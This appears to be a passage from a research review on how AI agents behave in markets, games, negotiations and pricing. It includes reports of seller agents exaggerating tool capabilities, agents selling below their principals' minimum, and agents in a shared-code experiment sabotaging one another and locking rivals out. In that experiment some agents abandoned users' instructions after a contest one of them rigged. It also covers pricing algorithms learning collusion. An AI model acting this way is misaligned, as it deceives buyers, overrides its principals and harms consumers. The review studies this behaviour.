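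Language models have made it easier to write a good job application. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for freelance work, gave subscribers to its higher membership plans a tool that writes a cover letter for a given job in one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million applications from the months before and after, measuring how closely each letter's keywords matched the job post's. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.31 standard deviations, and access to it most helped workers who had previously written generic letters.

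Employers soon gave such letters less weight. The link between a well-tailored letter and a callback (contact from the employer) weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers could not see who had used the tool. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters from the tool and by 36% for other letters, so people who still wrote their own letters probably gained less from tailoring them well. Some of the other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, though, whose GPT-4 version had come out a month earlier. The link between callbacks and workers' reputation scores strengthened by 22%, which favours established workers over newcomers.

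Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, but the people who got the jobs may still have changed. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same platform to estimate who would be hired. Before AI tools spread, a letter one standard deviation more customised than average improved a worker's chances as much as a $26 cut in the asking price, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. In their model, letters signalled ability because abler workers found it easier to put effort into them. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the same market without this signal, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

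The simulation assumes that letters lose all their value, whereas only about 17% of applications used the platform's tool in its first months. But relying on reputation instead may not make up for much of the loss, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Total surplus fell by only 1% in the simulation, so the main effect was on who got hired.

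### Listings written for AI buyers

Sellers have similar reasons to adapt when AI agents do the shopping. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to AI shoppers, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on which model did the shopping. In three quarters of cases the change was not significant, but in one case the gain was 23.6 points.

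Only one seller adapted in that experiment, but in *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) every seller could. In each simulated market, ten real data-collection tools competed to answer questions about Amazon products or Instagram accounts. Each tool had an AI agent that could rewrite the tool's description every round and was told only to get the tool selected more often. AI buyers chose tools based only on these descriptions. The researchers had already run every tool to learn which questions it could answer.

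Under all five models that Tang and colleagues tested, sellers claimed more and more for their tools, including data that the tools mostly failed to return. Under four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers kept most or all of their success. In 11 of the 16 markets with these four models, buyers ended up doing better than with the original descriptions, because longer lists of features helped them identify capable tools.

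With the fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another until their tool descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers then mostly picked whichever tool came first in the list. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% in the Amazon markets, where choosing at random would succeed 28% of the time, and from 77% to 40% in the Instagram markets. In shorter reruns of the Amazon market, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools return left only mild exaggeration, though a vendor who profits from exaggeration has little reason to add it.

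These markets had no reviews, prices or brand names, so they show what happens when buyers have only the seller's text. Evidence from a real marketplace is less dramatic. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) examined more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, and measured how much a listing's text helps to predict whether an AI agent would select it. After the release of ChatGPT, this measure rose by over 40% of the largest possible increase, while a study with human readers found little or no change for them. The data do not show whether sellers did this on purpose, copied successful rivals or changed their writing for other reasons.

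Sellers can also respond through prices. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car rental market in which language models played the renters and six sellers. The contracts included a pre-selected add-on, and half the renters had an AI assistant that could cancel it. When sellers' terms were fixed, assistants saved their users $13.7 a day. When sellers could change them, they cut their fees but raised the daily rate, and the saving fell to $8.7.

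A simpler model that did not use language models had forecast that renters without assistants would pay $3.6 more a day. In the simulation, their spending rose by only $0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. This result may not carry over to human customers, because the simulated renters read the terms on 82.5% of days, while field studies find that between 0.1% and 1% of shoppers open a licence agreement.

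### Competing for rank

Search engines and recommendation systems rank content, and the people who produce it compete for the top places. Suppose two creators want a top place worth 1, and each can tailor a page to the likely query at a cost equal to the amount of tailoring. If the more tailored page always wins, each creator has a reason to tailor slightly more than the other. Once the cost approaches 1, one of them does better to drop back to 0. The other can then cut back to just above 0 and still win, so the two start outdoing each other again.

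*Towards Socially-Beneficial Multi-Agent Systems* (Madmon, 2026) summarises research on this problem. Always showing the most relevant item can keep creators from ever settling, but another ranking rule guarantees that they settle if each keeps making changes that benefit itself. In the example, the system could give each creator a share of views proportional to its tailoring. Each creator's best response then changes gradually with the other's choice, and both settle at 1/4. The drawback is that users sometimes see the less relevant page.

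Ranking systems will probably come under more pressure as creators automate. Madmon reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning in repeated ranking contests did substantially better than models that were only prompted.

### When a robust rule costs little

A designer can make a rule harder to game by giving less weight to whatever is easy to fake, but this often discards useful information. Milli and colleagues give the example of a social network that ranks pages. Likes may predict a page's quality, but they are so easy to inflate that the rule that is most accurate once pages start gaming it gives them little weight.

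How much a designer has to give up depends largely on the cost of faking. If each point costs k in the applicant example, a bar of 5 lets in unqualified applicants equal to 10%/k of the total, and a bar just high enough to keep them out has a social burden of 0.1/k. Making faking ten times as expensive therefore reduces both to a tenth. Verification can have this effect. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms display their own records of what each tool has returned next to the seller's description, so that buyers can check the claims. (Some mechanisms instead use payments to make honesty each agent's best choice.)

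The conflict is also weaker if qualified people need less effort to produce a good signal. If each point took them 0.1 units of effort but still took unqualified applicants 1, a bar of 6 would result in no mistakes and the social burden would be 0.01. Cover letters worked partly this way until AI made them easy for everyone to write.

If applicants respond by improving, a demanding rule can leave them better qualified, so their effort is not simply wasted. The proof by Milli and colleagues also does not apply when some features are much easier to fake than others that are equally predictive. For example, if exam results cannot be faked and already capture everything that the number of books at home indicates about a pupil, the school can ignore the books without losing accuracy or burdening honest families.

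## How do language-model agents behave when their interests conflict?

AI agents that bargain or share a resource have to guess what the others will do, whereas people adapting to a published rule can study it before they act. Researchers first examined how language models handle this uncertainty by using small games whose payoffs appear in the prompt.

### Ten rounds with the same partner

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 1,224 two-player games, each with ten rounds and two actions per player. The models played against one another and against copies of themselves. They scored well in games where one outcome was clearly best for both players and in variants of the prisoner's dilemma. They did worse when both players wanted to match but preferred different options, as when one agent prefers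 free-form language and the other a structured protocol.

GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma mainly by defecting. When a scripted partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. This is consistent with game theory, because defection is the equilibrium when both players know which round is the last. But GPT-4 started cooperating again in the third round when the prompt simply mentioned that the partner sometimes makes mistakes.

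In repeated matching games, people usually take turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, even when its partner alternated. With the payoffs from the format example, an agent that always picks its preferred format against an alternating partner earns 5 in half of the rounds and −2 in the other half, or 1.5 on average. It would average 4 if it alternated in step with its partner. Its regret is still zero, because always picking the other format would have averaged only 0.5, so a low-regret algorithm could also get stuck on its preferred format.

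When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's moves, it correctly predicted the alternation from the fifth round onward but did not act on it. When it had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began to take turns from the sixth round. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a similar prompting method also made human partners more likely to believe they were playing with a person.

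Models newer than GPT-4 still coordinate poorly when they cannot communicate. In *GT-HarmBench*, two models chose the same option in 47% of games with conflicting preferences, slightly less often than if they had tossed coins. When their preferences did not conflict, models mostly picked the first option listed, which lets them coordinate only if both see the options in the same order.

### From 1.5% to 71.5% cooperation

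*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved similarly in games of competition and coordination but differed widely in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. The table gives the percentage of choices in which each of three models cooperated.

| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Last round |
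|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | below 2.7 |

Every model's prompt gave the number of rounds, so backward reasoning from the last round predicts defection throughout. Only models like GPT-5 Nano came close to this, and constant defection is not the most profitable strategy against many partners. One such partner plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating first and then copying the other side's previous move. Against it, with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator), constant defection earns 14 over ten rounds and constant cooperation earns 30. The highest possible total is 32, from cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro's play resembles this strategy.

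Claude Opus 4.6 often passed up the extra 2 points. Affonso suggests that its training has made cooperation a goal in itself, but acknowledges that the model may not reason backwards from the last round.

These rates partly depend on which partners each model played. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against scripted strategies, once each per game. The other 16, mostly cheaper models, also played one another. But different partners cannot explain the main gap, because GPT-5 Nano almost always defected even after its partner had cooperated.

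A principal who upgrades to a newer model may get an agent that cooperates much more or much less. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3.

The set-up of an experiment can matter as much as the model. In Affonso's data, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the same model cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when it had to answer without reasoning first. Llama 4 Scout's cooperation varied erratically with the number of earlier rounds it was shown. In one dilemma, it always cooperated when shown none, almost never when shown one or two, almost always when shown three, and never when shown five.

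Instructions also change what an agent pursues. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that most models play the best response for a stated payoff function when a prompt tells them to. If the prompt instead asks them to do well over several rounds and mentions that one side's gain need not be the other's loss, they tend to maximise the total payoff.

Reasoning before answering seems to make cooperation more conditional. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning models responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models. They also cooperated every time in a game where cooperation served each agent's own interest, whereas non-reasoning models sometimes did not. Reasoning models may follow incentives more closely, whether or not these favour cooperation, which may partly explain why they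 cooperate less in social dilemmas, as mentioned earlier.

### Haggling with private limits

In most negotiations, neither side knows the other's payoffs. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 simulated negotiations between an AI seller with a secret minimum price and an AI buyer with a secret maximum. If the seller will take $60 and the buyer will pay $100, a deal creates a gain of $40, and the price only determines how they split it. At $90, the seller gets $30 of the gain, or 75%.

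Five models from 2025 each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings. The seller always named the first price.

| Model | Share of the gain as buyer | Share of the gain as seller |
|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 24.3% | 57.6% |

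OpenAI's o3 won by opening high as a seller, at about three times its minimum price compared with about twice for the other models, and then conceding faster than any of them. This let it charge more to buyers that put up little resistance without losing the rest, and it closed 95.6% of the deals that could benefit both sides. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly and got the smallest share, yet it closed the fewest deals, 86.4%.

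In a third of the listings, no price could suit both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. The prompts forbade agents from accepting a loss, and most sellers rarely did. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. A strong negotiator can push a weaker agent into breaking its principal's instructions.

The buyer's share ranged from 11.6% to 61.8% depending on which models were negotiating. The pairing had less effect on whether they reached a worthwhile deal. In these experiments, better negotiating therefore mostly moved money from one principal to the other and added little to welfare. Every prompt recommended aggressive opening offers and gradual concessions, so the results also partly reflect how well the models follow advice.

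Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models to negotiate. Imitating transcripts from a stronger model roughly doubled their share of the gain but made them close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 brought the number of deals back up but reduced their share of the gain. The reward was the same for walking away from a bad deal as for accepting one at a loss, so the models learned to close deals.

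A model's share of the gain also depends on its opponent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes 1,440 supply-chain negotiations between GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, and all of them ended in agreement. When GPT-5.2 bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 37.9% of the gain. Because both agents had the same habits, that figure does not predict how GPT-5.2 would do as a buyer against another model.

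The best models already negotiate well by human standards. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that a representative frontier agent matched or outperformed trained business-school students. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several language models earned similar totals in the same trading games, but the models made more conservative offers.

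### An office market with real goods

Simulated agents receive their principals' limits as exact numbers, but the agents in Anthropic's Project Deal, run in December 2025, first had to find out what their principals wanted. Claude interviewed 69 employees of the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell or buy and at what price. Each person's agent then traded on Slack with a $100 budget, without consulting anyone.

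Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know which market would count until they had answered a survey about all four. The one that counted was an all-Opus market, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People then brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

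In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, where the median price was $12, Opus earned $2.68 more when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. In one case, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 when the seller had Opus and $38 when the seller had Haiku, with the same buyer and seller both times.

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice that they got worse deals. On a fairness scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Haiku at 4.06 and deals by Opus at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. This group is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus, but any difference was far from obvious to the people it affected. Customers cannot be relied on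 to drive weak agents out of a market if they cannot tell that they got a worse price.

The sample limits how far these results generalize. The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded with colleagues using their employer's money, and all the agents were Claude models. Nobody had much reason to deceive anyone. The estimated price effects may also be somewhat too large, because Opus agents may have sought out better opportunities as well as bargaining better.

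Still, a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had similar results. Employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them. Reruns of the markets with other models and instructions showed that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. However, the agents fell short mainly because they did not know enough about their principals. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked pairs of books the way its principal did 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

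In Project Deal, Anthropic found that instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after accounting for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. Instructions may matter more when people compete to write the best ones. MIT Sloan reports on a tournament in which entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better overall, and aggressive agents failed to reach a deal more often.

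A shopping agent can also lose money before it starts to haggle. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where AI agents represent customers and businesses, buyers tended to accept the first offer that arrived, which gave fast offers an advantage over good ones. Sellers in such a market have more reason to invest in speed than in quality. The buyers that picked the first tool listed when all the descriptions looked alike had a similar weakness.

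### Copies that make the same choice

When many agents have the same role and run on the same model, their similarity can itself cause problems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. Their incentives were those of a many-player prisoner's dilemma, and they soon set up programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

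Copies of a model also make the same choices when nothing rewards it. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started on a shared software project at the same moment gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents adopted one strategy and then defected at the same time, which reduced everyone's payoff. (In a pricing game, which a later section covers, they matched one another's prices.)

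Some arithmetic shows why similarity hurts when agents need to do different things. Suppose two agents must each choose server A or B, and do best on different ones. If both choose A with the same probability p, independently of each other, they end up on different servers with probability

2p(1 − p),

which is at most 1/2. If they always reason their way to the same answer, the probability is zero.

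The same habit is an advantage when agents need to make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of a model played single rounds without communication, after being told that their partner was a copy. In most types of two-player game, they did better than they would have at a Nash equilibrium. The open models fell below the Nash level in games where the two players had to choose differently or preferred different options, and most models fell below it in team games with three actions. Larger models were no more successful than smaller ones.

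Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. Even so, a designer who has agents check one another cannot treat copies of one model as independent checks.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's most direct test of conflict had three copies of a model work on the same program. Each copy had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, so at most one could succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

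With every model, the agents soon interpreted the others' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it while protecting their own. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent shut the others out by force, all but one gave up, all agreed on a truce, or the conflict never ended.

| Model | How runs ended |
|---|---|
| **Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6** | Mostly by force or not at all |
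| **Opus 4.8** | Mostly settled within two hours |
| **Mythos Preview** | Mostly settled within two hours, often after one agent had locked out the others |
| **Mythos 5** | 98% in a truce |

In many of the truces, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They then undid the damage, explained the problem and asked a human to decide. That is probably what all three principals would have wanted. In some runs with Mythos 5, however, the agents reached a truce only after one of them had won by force and then backed down.

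In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict themselves with a contest over which version of the program ran best. The agent programming in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but favoured Rust. The losers accepted the result, and so abandoned their users' instructions under a rule that no user had approved. Agents can therefore resolve a conflict peacefully without producing a good outcome for their principals.

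The experiment shows what current agents can do when nobody has planned for a conflict. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use, but the experiment does not measure how often such conflicts arise. All three agents had broad powers over the server, which a careful operator could have withheld.

### Equilibrium as a forecast

In some games, equilibrium predicts language models' behaviour quite well. The models Affonso tested approximately played the equilibrium in matching pennies, a purely competitive game in which each side has to be unpredictable. They also bid close to their true values in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, which makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy.

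Theory gives some reason to expect more of this over time. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that agents approach a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game if they use past play to predict what the others are likely to do and respond optimally to those predictions. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) extends this result to agents whose responses are only approximately optimal, as those of reasoning language models might be.

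However, the proof describes the long run of an endless game, and many negotiations end after a few messages. It also does not establish which equilibrium the agents will approach, which in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could be permanent cooperation or permanent defection. For the proof to apply, the agents must also act on their forecasts, but GPT-4 predicted that its partner would alternate and did not act on that prediction.

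Another difficulty is that a model may not be pursuing its payoffs in the game. An agent that cooperates in the last round may be making a mistake, or it may care about fairness or its partner's payoff. If it does care about these things, it may be playing an equilibrium of a different game from the one the designer wrote down. An analyst can explain almost any behaviour by adjusting the payoffs until they fit, but the adjusted payoffs are of little use for prediction if they change with the next version of the model or the wording of the prompt.

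Equilibrium analysis is more reliable for finding what an environment rewards than for predicting what a particular model will do in it. Predicting a model's behaviour requires testing that model, with the instructions it will be given, against the partners it is likely to meet. This gives designers a reason to prefer environments in which good behaviour is also each agent's best choice, since these only require agents to follow their incentives. An environment that relies on a model's habit of cooperating may fail when the model is updated.

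### When a more capable model helps

There is strong evidence that better models negotiate better, but not every study agrees. *LLM Rationalis?*, a 2025 comparison of people with four language models, found no improvement in bargaining among the better models, which tended to stick to extreme positions whatever their leverage. This seems to conflict with the results of the Yale tournament and Project Deal. Different instructions may explain the discrepancy, since the Yale prompts described how to open and concede.

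More capable agents also handle bad information better. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent wasn't told that a source might be unreliable, but it could find out by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

In another experiment, agents needed to trust one another more. Each member of a group of four knew facts that the others lacked, and the facts all four knew pointed to the wrong choice. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Making an agent generally more suspicious would help with the lying scout but hurt in this experiment. Human institutions rely partly on reputation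 to establish whose word to trust, but AI agents mostly have no such record.

Progress on shared work has been less even. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents edited the same files, and many of their changes conflicted and never became part of the project. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. The finished games were bad with every model.

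More capable agents may also notice more opportunities to withhold help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied groups in which agents could help others without any loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 often reasoned about leverage and bargaining positions, even though the task involved no market or money. GPT-4.1 Mini almost never reasoned about withholding help, but its groups still did badly because it could not do the work well enough. An agent's written reasoning may be a rationalisation of its choice and not the cause, so the evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about results. If the reasoning does reflect the cause, greater skill would solve GPT-4.1 Mini's problem, but o3 would need a different goal or a reason to share.

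## What do learning algorithms settle on when they play each other?

Much of the software that sets prices or places bids tries an action, records the payoff and adjusts, without reasoning about its rivals. When two such algorithms interact, each adapts to a rival that is also changing. Whether they end up competing or colluding depends largely on how they learn, and the standard way to study this is to have two sellers set prices repeatedly.

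### Two sellers and two benchmark prices

Suppose two firms sell similar products that each cost c to make. In the *logit Bertrand model*, the share of potential buyers who choose seller 1 is

Q₁ = exp(μ(a − p₁)) / [exp(μ(a − p₁)) + exp(μ(a − p₂)) + exp(μa₀)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of both products, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how strongly buyers react to price. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − c)Q₁. A seller that undercuts its rival slightly wins some of the rival's customers but not all of them.

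The *competitive price* p\* is the price in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. It solves

p\* = c + (1/μ) · [1 + 1/(1 + exp(μ(a₀ − a + p\*)))].

The *monopoly price* is the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit. The usual test case, with a = 2, a₀ = 0, c = 1 and μ = 4, gives the following outcomes.

| | Prices | Profit of each seller | Share of potential buyers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | 1.47, 1.47 | 0.223, 0.223 | 94% |
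| **Monopoly pricing** | 1.92, 1.92 | 0.337, 0.337 | 73% |
| **Seller 1 undercuts** | 1.66, 1.92 | 0.412, 0.201 | 84% |

Moving from competitive to monopoly pricing raises joint profit by 0.23 but costs buyers 0.39, so welfare falls. The sellers face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price gains about 0.074 in that round, but loses about 0.115 in every later round if its rival then prices competitively forever. This punishment strategy, known as grim trigger, can therefore sustain the monopoly price if the discount factor δ is at least 0.39.

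### How Q-learners come to collude

Earlier simulations had produced high prices, but Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, were the first to show clearly that algorithms can learn the punishments that sustain them. They used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each seller keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of every price in every state of the market. The state is the pair of prices from the previous round, so with 15 possible prices there are 225 states and 3,375 entries. Every round has three steps:

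1. The seller looks up the current state s and picks the price with the highest estimate. With probability ε it picks a price at random instead, in order to explore. ε starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero.
2. It observes its profit π and the new state s′.
3. It updates the entry for the price p that it just charged and leaves all other entries alone:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, p) + α · [π + δ · (highest estimate in state s′)].

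The learning rate α sets how much weight the new experience gets.

The last term allows collusion. Suppose δ = 0.95 and a seller's rival charges the monopoly price. If the seller does the same, it earns 0.34 and the best estimate in the next state is, say, 6.7, so the bracket comes to 0.34 + 0.95 × 6.7 ≈ 6.7. Undercutting earns it 0.41, but if the rival tends to respond by cutting its price, the next state is worth less, say 6.2, and the bracket comes to 0.41 + 0.95 × 6.2 ≈ 6.3. The seller learns that undercutting is less profitable, although nobody programmed either algorithm to make threats.

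Calvano and colleagues measured collusion as the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits that the sellers captured. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, this share ranged from about 70% to 90%. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

The researchers then tested whether punishment was keeping prices high. After the algorithms had settled, they forced one to undercut the other for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both prices then rose back to their old level, mostly within five to seven rounds. The forced price cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the algorithms had no memory of past prices, or gave little weight to future profits, most of the extra profit disappeared.

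The algorithms never learned grim trigger, because a single random experiment would have set off a permanent price war. Only more forgiving strategies survived the exploration phase, so the resulting collusion is more robust to errors than the textbook version.

### Doubts about the simulations

At typical settings, the algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is about 19 months at one price change a minute, or 97 years at one an hour. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise much earlier, but they leave open how long collusion would take in practice.

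A firm could instead train its algorithm in a simulation, where mistakes lose no money. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes the exploration phase of these experiments as a "costless pre-game". But the algorithm would then face a rival it had not trained with, and the same review cites a 2021 finding that Q-learners stop colluding and price competitively when they meet new opponents.

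Most of the simulations also give both sellers the same algorithm and settings, which real firms might not choose. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) lets each seller choose how much its algorithm explores. A seller that explores more than its rival can undercut more often while the rival's algorithm keeps cooperating. This gives both sellers a reason to explore more, which makes collusion harder to sustain. Cost differences matter less. When Calvano and colleagues cut one seller's unit cost to a quarter of the other's, the sellers still captured 71% of the profit gap.

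The outcome also depends on the choice of algorithm. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that Q-learners do not collude if they keep exploring enough, and that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

Some researchers also doubt that the high prices always amount to collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes *genuine* collusion, which rests on rewards and punishments, from *spurious* collusion, in which the algorithms fail to discover that undercutting would raise their profits. Calvano and colleagues have good evidence that the collusion they found was mostly genuine. In their main setting, both sellers played exact best responses to each other in half of the runs, and on average a seller could have gained only 0.2% by switching to its best response. Buyers pay the same price either way, but spurious collusion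 should disappear once a firm adopts better software.

### Evidence from petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from the German petrol stations mentioned earlier. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not observe which stations used pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, how closely its prices followed oil prices, and how closely they followed the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed suddenly within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

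Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether a given station would, since a brand's headquarters may support adoption for reasons unrelated to local conditions. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, put the resulting rise in margins at roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted. (Earlier estimates from the same project, quoted in the first section, were lower, so the pattern is more certain than its exact size.)

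The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. Margins did not rise at stations without local rivals, which should also have gained if the software had merely predicted demand better. In the small markets, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Where they all did, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

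It is less clear that the algorithms learned to collude. Software that immediately matches every price cut would also discourage undercutting, without any learning. Stations in a market may also have bought the same software, in which case its supplier could have coordinated their prices. Clark and Ershov call for a census of pricing software to find out.

### Low regret is not enough

Many learning algorithms guarantee low regret instead of estimating long-run values. When these algorithms play each other, the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that prices can still be arbitrarily high in such an equilibrium.

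They use a version of the market in which everyone has to buy from one of the sellers, with c = 0 and μ = 1, so the competitive price is 2. Suppose both sellers always charge the same price, 4 in 80% of rounds and 16 in the rest. Each earns 3.2 a round on average. No fixed price would have earned more than about 2.5, because a high price wins almost no buyers when the rival charges 4, and a low price earns little even when the rival charges 16. So neither seller has any regret, although both always charge at least twice the competitive price.

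*Swap regret* detects the problem. It measures how much more an agent would have earned by replacing each action it used with another, wherever that action occurred. Over T rounds, if the agent played aₜ and its rival bₜ, the average swap regret is

max over π of (1/T) · Σₜ [u(π(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where u is the agent's payoff and π assigns a replacement to every action. Ordinary regret allows only replacements that turn every action into the same one. In the example, a seller that had charged 13.5 instead of 16 and 3.2 instead of 4 would have earned about 4.3 a round. Its swap regret is therefore about 1.1.

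Algorithms can follow such a pattern, but they are contrived: they must keep to a schedule set in advance and switch to ordinary learning if the rival departs from it. Common low-regret algorithms such as multiplicative weights, which steadily shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more, do not do this. When Nisan and Zerah ran two of them in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, both reached the competitive price.

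These two algorithms are *mean-based*, meaning they almost never play an action whose average payoff so far is clearly below another's. In the example, a constant price of 13.5 has an average payoff of 2.5, against 2.4 for a price of 4 and 1.6 for a price of 16. A mean-based seller would therefore abandon the pattern.

### Learners that cannot collude

Nisan and Zerah identify a broader class of algorithms that end up competing. An action is *d-dominated* if some single alternative would have earned more in all but a fraction d of the rounds so far. An algorithm is *domination-avoiding* if, for every h > 0, there is a d > 0 such that in the long run it plays d-dominated actions in at most a fraction h of rounds, whatever its opponents do. Such an algorithm eventually plays an action only rarely if one alternative would almost always have earned more. All mean-based algorithms and all algorithms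 with low swap regret have this property.

The proof that such sellers compete works by elimination. In the usual test case, if neither seller ever charges more than 1.92, any price above 1.66 earns less than 1.66 would, whatever the rival does. Both sellers eventually learn to stop charging more than 1.66. Once they have, every price above 1.55 is a mistake, then every price above 1.51, then 1.49, and so on down towards 1.47. A similar argument rules out prices that are too low. If the sellers choose from a grid of prices, both end up within two steps of the competitive price in almost every round.

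This theorem does not apply to Q-learners, because they count the value of the next state as well as the current profit. Remembering past prices would not be enough to exempt them, since a seller could run a separate domination-avoiding algorithm for each pair of previous prices and still be domination-avoiding. A Q-learner that has learned that undercutting leads to a price war can keep charging a price that earns less in every round than undercutting would. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result, since any sufficiently clever agent may be able to do the same.

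### Seven learners in a round robin

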